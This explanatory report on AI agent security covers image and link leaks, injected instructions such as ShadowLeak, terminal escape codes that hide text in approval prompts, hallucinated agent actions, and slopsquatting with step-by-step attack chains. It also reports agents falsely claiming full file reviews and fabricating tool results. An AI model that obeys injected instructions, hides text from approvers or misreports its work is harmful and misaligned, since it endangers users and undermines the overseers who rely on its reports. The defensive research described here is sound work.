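The most direct defence against leaks through images is not to load them automatically. An interface can show a placeholder, or display only images that the application produced. Users lose pictures from the web, and links can still leak data. Amazon fixed a leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by not rendering links, according to *Trust No AI*. A milder measure is to show the full address before the user opens a link. However, few people would recognise encoded data in a long address, and nobody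 could see the invisible characters in the 2024 Copilot attack.

If an application has to load images from other hosts, its allowlist should name exact hosts and, where possible, exact paths. Microsoft's list permitted every address ending in `sharepoint.com`, which includes sites that outside customers create. Reddy and Gujral also suggest a signed image proxy, a server that fetches an image only if its address carries a valid signature. This works if the application signs addresses it has chosen itself, but if it signs every address in the model's output, the proxy becomes another service that forwards data.

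Reddy and Gujral rate both a strict CSP and a signed proxy as able to stop a leak like EchoLeak. They did not test these ratings, and the one for the CSP holds only if no permitted host forwards requests. They expect that labelling external content as untrusted would not stop the leak by itself.

Links can also cause harm without carrying any data. In May 2026, researchers at the security firm Permiso reported that ChatGPT's web interface loaded images and showed working links from a page it had just summarised. According to Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026), an attacker could use this to put phishing links, fake security alerts and QR codes inside an answer. A rule against external links wouldn't remove the text of a fake alert, and a user can scan a QR code with a phone that the company doesn't control.

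Controls on the display also can't stop a request that comes from somewhere else. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack in which an instruction hidden in an email made ChatGPT's research agent find private data in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request never passed through the user's browser. Stopping it would have required limiting the agent's own web access.

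### Control characters in a terminal

Terminals receive formatting commands in the same stream as ordinary text. *Standards for ANSI escape codes* (2025) traces the format of these commands to a 1976 standard. Each command begins with the escape character. For example, `ESC[31m` turns the text after it red. Many language models can produce the escape character. In a demonstration in Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, a user asked a small command-line program to summarise a web page, and instructions on the page made the model include commands in its answer that cleared the screen and moved the cursor.

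The characters can also come from a tool. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) reports that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, printed tool descriptions and results without removing escape sequences. In one test, a tool returned a description of the user's computers that included a sentence the developer couldn't see, because it was in white text on a white background. The model read the sentence and later recommended downloading Python packages from the server named in it. Other sequences could overwrite an instruction with a reassuring security report, or show a link whose visible address differed from its real one.

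Some terminal escape sequences do more than change the screen. Embrace The Red used one to put text on the user's clipboard. Most of the terminals it tested removed the final line break from pasted text, but some kept it, so pasting a command into those terminals also ran it. Another sequence made the macOS Terminal look up a domain name. Data placed in that name could then leave the computer without the user clicking anything.

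Hidden or altered text is especially dangerous when a person has to approve an agent's actions. OSV's vulnerability database entry *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026) describes a flaw in the agent software OpenClaw. Tool titles could carry control sequences into approval prompts and permission logs, so a malicious tool could change what the user saw before approving an action and what the log showed afterwards. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in March 2026 by cleaning the titles at their source and removing a wider range of sequences. releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-47090* describes a similar flaw in Claude HUD, a status display for Claude Code. Claude HUD built links from folder and branch details without removing control characters, so an attacker could forge prompts and write to the clipboard.

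Both flaws were in the software around the model, so testing the model would not have found them. garak, a scanner for weaknesses in language models, checks whether a model will emit raw escape codes. Passing that check does not protect against codes in a tool's title or a folder's name.

Trail of Bits recommends replacing every escape character with a visible placeholder before printing. This disables escape sequences but not backspaces, which Embrace The Red also used to hide text in its tests. Embrace The Red suggests an allowlist of characters, and its code makes control characters visible, showing escape as `^[`. A program that needs coloured output can add its own formatting after this step.

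Removing control characters still leaves some text that terminals do not display. *The Invisible Payload* (Vaughan, 2026) discusses Rashidi's research on a group of Unicode characters that are invisible in common terminals, chat windows and code editors but that a model receives like any other text. A tool's description can therefore look harmless in an approval prompt while giving the model extra instructions. The harness should remove invisible characters with an allowlist before the text reaches either the user or the model, so that the user approves the same text the model reads.

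## When does a hallucination become a wrong action?

The payments assistant's invented €1,840 became a wrong action when the harness ran the payment call without checking the amount.

### Hallucinated actions and other mistakes

An agent can make a wrong payment without hallucinating. If a supplier misprints an invoice and the agent copies the misprint, the payment is wrong even though the model read everything correctly. An agent may also misunderstand the software it operates, plan badly, or lose relevant material to its limited context length. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "hallucinated action" for actions that result from something the model fabricated or misperceived in its context.

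Treating hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones leaves out guesses that happen to be correct. An assistant might enter €1,480 for an invoice without reading the PDF and pay exactly the right amount. Checking the payment would not expose the guess, and the assistant could guess again on the next invoice.

The distinction affects the repair. Teaching an agent more about a program helps if it didn't know which button to press. It may not help an agent that ignores what is on the screen, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it can even make the model rely more on prior knowledge and less on its context. They divide hallucinated actions into three kinds, according to what the action contradicts:

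- An action can be unfaithful to the task instructions. The user asks the assistant to pay one invoice, and it also pays an older one because it infers an intention the user never stated.
- It can be unfaithful to the interaction history. The context already contains a confirmation of the payment, and the assistant pays again.
- It can be unfaithful to what the environment shows. The supplier lookup returns no account, and the assistant carries on as though it had returned one.

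### Where in the loop the error starts

The same wrong action can have different causes. An agent may pay an invoice twice because it planned badly, or because a summary of the conversation left out the first payment. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies hallucinations by the stage at which they arise. The table applies these stages to the invoice task.

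| Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The plan misreads the goal, or omits or misorders steps | The assistant plans to pay before it looks up the account |
| Tool selection | The model picks an irrelevant or nonexistent tool | It calls a refund tool that the harness doesn't offer |
| Tool calling | The model omits, mistakes or invents an argument | It enters €1,840 |
| Perception | The model misreads what comes back | It reads "pending" as "paid" |
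| Memory | The agent retrieves or stores the wrong information | It reuses an account number that the supplier has closed |
| Communication | One agent passes false information to another | It tells a bookkeeping agent that the invoice is settled |

The harness immediately rejects a call to a nonexistent tool. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that agent frameworks already use rules to catch many obvious errors, so hallucinations that pass a format check and let the agent keep running can be especially risky. The €1,840 is a hallucination of this kind.

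In their survey, Lin and colleagues list eighteen causes of hallucination, and developers can address several of them. Tool descriptions may be incomplete, or a tool may have changed since the model's training. An agent may also fail to recognise that it can't complete a step with the tools and information it has, and invent a missing parameter, which fits the case of the missing PDF. Lin and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly than Zhang and colleagues do. They include plans with faulty logic and even observations distorted by a broken camera, where the model may have invented nothing.

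### A password in the wrong chat

Zhang and colleagues' main example comes from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm in which language models play the agent's coworkers. The agent had to tell several people that their passwords were invalid. After writing to Mike Chen, it needed to click a button and then type Mark Johnson's user name to open a chat with him. The agent combined the two steps into one malformed click, and the page didn't change.

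The researchers attribute that first mistake to limited knowledge of how to operate web pages. The hallucination came in the next step. The agent's context still showed the chat with Mike, but the agent acted as if it had opened the chat with Mark, so it sent Mark's password to Mike. The agent may then mistake one colleague's new password for the other's and set it on both accounts.

There was no attacker, and the messaging software did what the agent told it to. A tool that required a recipient's name with every message would have prevented this leak, because the destination would not have depended on which chat was open.

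### Freezing the moment of decision

Such errors are hard to study because a second run of the same task may take a different path. Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six existing test environments, including simulated offices, websites, a desktop computer and code repositories, and looked for conditions that repeatedly led to hallucinations. They discarded failures with other causes and kept steps where the context contained enough evidence for a correct decision. They saved everything the model had received at each of these steps, so researchers can give the same input to any model and examine the next action it proposes. To get more cases, the team also had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite details such as a colleague's question.

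The benchmark covers six risk settings, one of which has two versions. The last two columns give the share of snapshots in which each model hallucinated.

| Risk setting | What the agent faces | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope query | A colleague asks something the agent can't know | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Unexpected transition | An action didn't have the expected effect | 0.385 | 0.205 |
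| Unachievable goal | The task requires something that doesn't exist | 0.593 | 0.457 |
| Ill-specified instructions | The task is ambiguous, incomplete or misleading | 0.348 | 0.203 |
| Flawed history, repetitive | The agent has been repeating itself | 0.345 | 0.325 |
| Flawed history, erroneous | The environment has reported an error | 0.311 | 0.185 |
| Pop-up distraction | An advertisement or survey appears | 0.000 | 0.150 |
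| Overall | | 0.339 | 0.290 |

In one out-of-scope case, an agent asked a chief technology officer to approve taking some code repositories offline for an inspection. When she asked how long it would last, the agent answered "1-2 weeks", which had no basis in its context. In a case with an unachievable goal, a GPT-4o agent had instructions to sort a list by a column called "Company eye". No such column existed, so the agent selected "Company", although it had a command for reporting that a task was infeasible.

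A second model, again o4-mini, judged each action together with the reasoning the agent had written before it. It gave 2 points for a faithful action, 1 for an incomplete one, such as continuing to scroll in search of a missing field, and 0 for a hallucination. The published averages run from 0 to 1, so the three grades count as 1, ½ and 0. If C is the set of snapshots and u(c) is the score on snapshot c, then

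utility score = (1/|C|) × Σ u(c)

hallucination rate = (number of snapshots with u(c) = 0) / |C|

GPT-4o's utility score was 0.569 and Claude's was 0.585. These scores and the hallucination rates imply that GPT-4o acted faithfully in about 48% of cases and Claude in about 46%. Claude hallucinated less because more of its actions were incomplete. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, had a hallucination rate of 0.324, slightly lower than GPT-4o's.

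Small differences between models deserve little weight because the judge's scores matched human labels only 75.6% of the time on a sample of 160 cases. The hallucination category is also looser than its definition. In their analysis of unexpected transitions, the researchers include agents that gave up after a failed step, even though they say these agents did not hallucinate success.

MIRAGE-Bench tests models at moments likely to provoke hallucinations and gives each model only one step to respond, so GPT-4o's rate of 0.339 does not mean that a third of its actions are hallucinations. Qiu and colleagues built a later benchmark by inserting errors into real agent records, partly because natural hallucinations are relatively infrequent and appear unpredictably. The models tested in MIRAGE-Bench are also old by now.

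### Measurements from 2026

Newer studies measure narrower failures, so they don't show whether a recent model would still send the password to Mike. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks, including a security audit and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The files fitted within each model's context, and the prompts didn't pressure the agents or encourage them to cut corners. They then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read.

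Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 made the false claim in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 made it in 8 of 82, but did not mention the gap in another 54. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

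Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from hallucination because they check a claim against the agent's own tool records instead of the input or facts about the world. Zhang and colleagues' scheme would classify a claim to have read an unopened file as contradicting the interaction history. The cause of the false claim matters more than its label, but Smyth and colleagues don't establish the cause. The model may have failed to track which steps it had completed, or its training may have rewarded reports that look complete.

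*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a tool returns nothing usable. In one example, a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns the status "ok" with the value `#Zx!!`. An honest agent reports that the value is unreadable, whereas a fabricating one might give a balance of $4,182.30. In the main experiment, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error or a timeout, but 45.3% when it reported success and returned `[REDACTED]` in place of the value. The 45.3% includes answers that repeated the useless value as if it were the balance, and refusals that gave a false reason, so the model invented a number less often than that.

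Sometimes the harness contributes to fabricated tool use. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the share of wrong-answer runs with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5% across thirteen models. In 462 of the 469 wrong runs in which proprietary models called no tool, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The harness gave priority to the final answer and stopped, so the tool never ran and the user received the result the model had predicted. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with an interface designed for such calls. Stopping generation after the tool request would prevent this failure whichever model the agent uses.

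Giving a model access to sources helps but leaves many errors. On *HalluHard* (2026), a deliberately difficult test of answers over several turns, web search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. On the test's coding questions, however, the rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

### Why models guess

Models hallucinate partly because of how they learn. Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to a large collection of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this produces errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. A model can learn grammar and spelling from patterns in the text, but it can't infer a person's birthday that way.

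Their proof turns generation into a sorting task. Imagine a mixture of texts, half of them valid and half random errors. A language model can sort them by accepting every text to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold. If it sorts badly, it must also generate errors:

generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ measures how far the model's total probability for the accepted texts is from their true total. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the model has no information about the dates, it sorts valid texts from erroneous ones at close to chance, with an error rate of about one half, and nearly all the dates it generates may be wrong. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least about the share of facts that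 appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but common tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that most popular tests score answers this way. They also tried a simple safeguard, having GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who compared accuracy alone would reject the safeguard.

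They propose stating the cost of an error in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining costs nothing, a guess that is right with probability p has a positive expected score only when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. For a payment, the right penalty depends on the amount and whether the company can get the money back. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

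This theory explains invented birthdays better than it explains the password. The name of the open chat was in the agent's context, so the agent didn't need to recall a rare fact. The argument about scoring applies more naturally to agents. A test that rewards only completed tasks gives no credit to an agent that reports a missing PDF, and occasionally rewards one that guesses the amount. But Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on factual questions, not tool calls. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on open-ended conversation is another cause, because it encourages models to fill gaps with plausible content, but they didn't test this explanation.

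An experiment by Sethi and colleagues gives some evidence that models guess when their instructions give no alternative. They added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to label the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%, so the model could evidently detect most failures once it had to report them. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed.

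### How one error reaches later steps

Once a false statement enters the context, later steps can use it without making any new mistake. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that misidentified three regions in its first step. It passed the wrong definitions to a Python tool, which calculated correctly from them and returned a wrong result. The paper identifies the source of such a failure as the earliest step that, if corrected, would lead to the right answer when the agent continued from there.

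An error stored in memory can affect later tasks. According to Lin and colleagues, agents tend to trust stored information without checking it, and the summaries they store may omit or distort details. If the assistant records O'Brien Paper's account number incorrectly, it may pay the wrong account next month even if it reads that month's invoice correctly.

Errors can also make new errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained,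 the less accurate the models became. Larger models had the same problem, and the researchers also report it on more realistic agent tasks.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. But an agent can't always ignore its history, because it may need an account number it found twenty steps earlier. If that number was wrong, reasoning may prevent new mistakes without correcting it.

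### Small errors over many steps

The usual calculation assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before, and that the agent never corrects an error. The chance of completing t steps without a mistake is then pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. Sinha and colleagues also turn the formula around to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

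H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, the task length H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes H about ten times larger, so an improvement that looks negligible on a short test can matter a great deal to an agent.

The experiment contradicts the assumption that accuracy stays constant. Qwen3-32B, answering without prior reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below one half within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. Reasoning models do far better. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which means about one error in 10,000 steps if its errors were independent. However, the task is artificial and simpler than most of the work agents do.

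The other assumption, that the agent never recovers, is often too pessimistic. A program that fails its tests or a database that rejects a query gives the agent a chance to try again. Suppose the agent makes an error in a fraction e of its steps and corrects a fraction c of those errors before they do harm. Its chance of finishing t steps with no uncorrected error becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))ᵗ

An agent's success rate on a long task depends heavily on how many errors are corrected. With a 1% error rate per step over 100 steps, correcting half the errors raises the success rate from 37% to 61%, and correcting nine in ten raises it to 90%. These figures assume that errors are independent.

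Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history reduced the influence of earlier mistakes, but doing this can also prevent recovery. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found that running every step in complete isolation makes local errors irreversible, because later steps lack the memory needed to repair them. A harness could instead keep the tool results and drop the model's own conclusions, although the model would then have to work those out again.

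Feedback helps only if it reveals the error and the model responds to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled explicit tool errors honestly but often failed when the tool reported success. GPT-4o still hallucinated in 31% of the MIRAGE-Bench cases where the environment had already reported an error. Some actions produce no warning. Once the money has gone, a payment service returns the same confirmation for €1,840 as for €1,480, so the assistant has no reason to check the amount.

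## Can attackers exploit the names that models invent?

Unlike an invented payment amount, an invented package name can become real if someone registers it. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers install from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that does not exist. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads `@opentelemetry/auto`, a nonexistent package that sounds like part of a real project. Outsiders can't register that name because someone else owns its prefix, but they can register many other invented names.

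If a coding agent invents a package name that nobody has registered, the mistake usually becomes obvious. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages* describes an agent that made up a plausible package name, and the build then failed with a "module not found" error. If an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent sees no error.

### From an invented name to an attacker's code

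Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting, a blend of "AI slop" and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspellings of popular packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sets out the steps:

1. The attacker asks one or more models many programming questions and collects the package names that don't exist.
2. The attacker registers some of those names and uploads malicious packages under them.
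3. A developer asks the same model, or a similar one, for code.
4. The model's answer includes one of the names.
5. The package manager, the program that downloads packages, finds the name in the registry and installs the attacker's package.
6. The attacker's code runs on the developer's computer.

An attacker needs only an email address to open a PyPI or npm account, and neither registry reviews a first upload. Collecting invented names is also cheap; Churilov's experiment, with almost 200,000 answers, cost about $1,160.

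The attacker never has to show the agent any text. The name comes from the model, so a harness that tracked outside influence on the command would find none. The command is also well formed, and the package manager runs it correctly.

A developer who types an install command may notice an unfamiliar name, open the project's page and see that it appeared last week. An agent that installs packages without asking gives the developer no chance to do this. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, a post for the security company Aikido, therefore recommends treating unattended installation as a privileged operation. Packages can run a script during installation, so the attacker may already have the developer's passwords and access keys by the time the agent finds that the package lacks the functions it expected.

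### How often models invent package names

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often models invent package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open models were invented. The models produced 205,474 different invented names, and 81% of these names were each produced by only one model.

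Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Half the prompts came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. In November, Churilov checked every suspect name against the live registries twice, at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented if it did not exist when the model generated it, even if someone registered it later.

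Churilov also excluded correct import statements, which can look like hallucinations. For instance, programmers install the image library Pillow as `pillow` but import it as `PIL`.

| Model | Invented share of Python mentions | Invented share of JavaScript mentions | Invented share of all mentions | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
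| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

These rates are about the same as those of the better commercial models in the earlier study, where GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest, at 3.59%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, is no longer worse than the commercial ones, but small open models still are. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open models to recommend packages, and between 16.1% and 47.9% of the names were invented.

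All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but Churilov's counts imply that they account for 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all five models. Some can't be registered by an attacker, including four npm names whose prefix belongs to an existing organisation. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned the same informal names from similar training text, or extended the same naming conventions too far, but didn't test either explanation.

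The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found almost no invented imports when six models were given ordinary tasks that used well-known libraries. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) found higher rates when prompts asked for packages directly. GPT-4o-mini's rate for Python rose from 8.36% on plain programming questions to 37.09% when the prompt told it to supply a package. Like the payment tool's mandatory amount field, a prompt that demands a package leaves the model little room to report that it has nothing suitable.

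Churilov's results may not carry over to current coding agents. The models had no access to search or a package registry, and an agent that looks up packages before choosing one could avoid many of these errors. However, the measured rates could also be too low, because the prompts had been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them.

### Do attackers register these names?

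An accident allowed Churilov to test whether publishing invented names attracts registrations. Churilov had sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket a list of the names that all five models invented. A day later, on 30 April 2026, the list was mistakenly put in a public repository, where it remained available until November.

By then, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. The rate was almost the same for published names (1 of 104) as for the others (24 of 2,178). In the main comparison, which matched names by frequency and length, none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones had been registered.

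This is weak evidence that publishing such a list is safe. With so few names, the test could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to at least about 10.5%. Few attackers may have seen the list, since its archived copy had only 20 downloads.

A registration isn't necessarily an attack, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was a placeholder whose publisher described it as a reservation, and a third was empty. Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22.

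The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the experiment. The registries had already removed the malware. Because these packages once existed, the models may have learned their names from real text. On npm, 13 of the names now have security placeholders, which prevent attackers from registering them again.

Other evidence suggests that invented names can attract installations. Durnas recounts an experiment by Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security, who noticed in early 2024 that models kept suggesting the same nonexistent Python package. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

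In another case, the name of a nonexistent npm package, which nobody had planted, appeared in a set of 47 model-written skills, which are instruction files that coding agents load for particular tasks. Developers copied the files into other projects, and the name reached 237 repositories before Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered it in January 2026. The package continued to receive a couple of downloads a day, which Durnas attributes to agents following the instructions. Once the name was in a file, an agent could try to install the package without inventing the name itself.

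Durnas also describes a confirmed malicious npm package whose name resembles a shortened version of a real package's name. It still had 233 weekly downloads in early February. The name fits the pattern of slopsquatting, but Durnas acknowledges that nobody can prove what the attacker intended.

### Looking the name up

The simplest defence is to query the registry before installing anything. The harness extracts the package names from the model's output, ignores standard library modules, and stops if any remaining name is not in the registry. This catches every unregistered name, provided the harness recognises import names that differ from package names.

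It stops working when the attacker registers the name:

| Who has registered the name | Result of the lookup | Result of the installation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Not found | Fails with an error |
| An attacker | Found | Installs the attacker's code |
| The project the developer wants | Found | Installs the right package |

A lookup shows only whether a package exists, so it can't distinguish the last two cases. In the first case, the package manager would have reported the error anyway, but the lookup can warn the developer before the name goes into a project file and someone registers it.

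The same weakness affects training methods that use a registry to teach models which names are real. As Churilov explains, an attacker who registers an invented name first can make such a method treat that name as valid.

Some detectors therefore examine the package's metadata, such as its age, author and number of releases. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) combined a registry lookup with a classifier that judged registered packages by their names and metadata. In runs with two Llama models, the system flagged 179 package suggestions. A lookup alone would have passed half of these because they were already on PyPI.

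This does not mean that half the suggestions were traps, because Raj and Sahu did not verify every package, and 36 of the 90 flags for registered packages concerned `PIL`, Pillow's import name. Two features, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, provided most of the classifier's signal, and a handwritten rule using only those two performed just as well. An attacker can add a GitHub link, but Raj and Sahu did not test the detector against packages with convincing metadata.

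Hillah and colleagues' system uses metadata to flag packages for review instead of blocking them. It looks for packages registered in the previous 180 days that also have only one release, no named author or almost no description. Each combination gets an initial probability of 25% to 40% that the package is a hallucination or a trap. These figures come from engineering judgement, not measured attacks. Across 1,734 code samples, the metadata rules raised ten flags that a lookup missed, all for the same two packages. They do not claim that either package was malicious. The test shows that metadata can bring a new package to a reviewer's attention, but it did not measure how many attacks this would catch.

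### Preventing the model from inventing a name

Another approach restricts the model while it generates the name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on a registry's names forming a finite list. It monitors the output for an installation command and intervenes only when the model starts to generate a package name.

Let L be the list of permitted names and s the part of the name generated so far. PackMonitor permits the next token t only if

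s + t is the beginning of at least one name in L

and it lets the name end only if s is itself in L. It gives every other token a probability of zero. If the list contained only `flask`, `pandas` and `requests`, a model that had generated `pan` could continue only towards `pandas`. PyPI has more than 700,000 packages, so PackMonitor converts the list into a searchable structure once and reuses it.

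In tests on five models, the rate of invented names in installation commands fell to zero. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had started at 11.6%. Each response took 0.05 to 0.3 seconds longer, and the models did no worse on a standard programming test.

The rate of invented names is zero by design, but the design guarantees only that each name is on the list. If the list is a copy of the whole registry, it includes any malicious packages registered before the copy was made. A model that can't finish an invented name must also choose another name, which may belong to the wrong package. Liu and colleagues allow for a shorter, curated list, which would exclude most malicious packages but also useful ones that nobody has approved yet. PackMonitor needs control over each token, so whoever runs the model has to install it.

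Other methods make invented package names less likely but don't eliminate them. Djire and colleagues compared seven of these methods on eight open models with at most 8 billion parameters, using 4,000 requests for packages in four programming languages. With default settings, the models invented 29.7% of names on average. Retrieval, which added information about real packages to the prompt, reduced this to 18.1%. It helped greatly with Ruby and Rust, but for JavaScript it made seven of the eight models worse and raised the average rate by 12.7 percentage points.

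Always choosing the most probable token and asking the model to criticise and revise its answer each reduced the average to 25.6%. The first method also did best on a measure of whether the recommended packages suited the task. This measure is needed because a model can avoid inventing names by recommending nothing.

In a second test, the prompts told the models to install packages that didn't exist. With default settings, Mistral-7B's rates across the four languages rose from 7.6–24.9% to 46.6–76.6%. Retrieval or self-revision gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but the rates often remained high. Methods that only change how the model chooses tokens did not reliably help, because none checks whether the package exists. An agent can be told to install a nonexistent package even without an adversarial user, as the copied skill files show.

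Li and Gao had GPT-4o-mini list the packages in its own code, check one by one whether each existed, and rewrite the code using only the ones it confirmed. Invented packages fell from 146 of 1,925 to 57 of 1,569. When they only told the model not to recommend nonexistent packages, 90 of 1,398 were invented. The one-by-one checks still relied on the model's memory, and a registry lookup would have found the remaining 57.

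### Installing only approved packages

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a cryptographic hash of its contents. Later installations get the same files, even if someone changes the package in the registry. This protects choices the developer has already made, but if an agent adds a malicious package and updates the lockfile, every other machine that installs from it will get the malicious package too. The agent should therefore be able to install from the lockfile but not change it without a review.

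A private mirror is a registry that a company runs for its own developers. If it holds only approved packages, a request for any other name fails, even if an attacker has registered that name publicly. This protection is lost if the mirror automatically fetches unknown packages from the public registry, or if the agent can contact that registry directly. None of the studies above measured how well lockfiles or mirrors work against slopsquatting, so the argument for using them is based on how they operate. They also add work, because someone has to review each new package and its dependencies.

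Approval also helps when an attacker influences the choice of package. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious instruction file can steer a coding agent towards a package the attacker has chosen. A registry lookup would find that package, but a mirror limited to approved packages would not supply it. A sandbox can limit what an unreviewed package's installation script can access.

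### Invented links and web addresses

Some code loads a package without installing it. For example, a web page can link to a file on a content delivery network, a service that keeps copies of files on servers around the world. Some of these networks serve files directly from npm packages. If the package in the link doesn't exist, an attacker can register it on npm, and the network will start serving the attacker's file. A check that looks only for installation commands would miss these links. Li and Gao found between 24 and 200 invented npm packages in such links for each of the four models they tested.

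They also found other invented names that an outsider could claim. Depending on the model, 1.67% to 3.35% of the web domains in the generated code were available to register or buy, though some had belonged to real projects and expired. For accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub, the range was 5.83% to 18.04%. The models also suggested plugins for automated builds, which download and run code from GitHub, and at least 70% of these could not be found. The tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models, so current rates may be much lower.

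Invented addresses can also mislead people who never write code. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports a test in which researchers asked a model where to log in to 50 brands. Of the 131 hostnames the model gave, 34% did not belong to the brand. Most of these were unregistered, parked or inactive, and the others belonged to unrelated businesses. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-4.1 and describes a typical question as a simple request for help finding a brand's login page.

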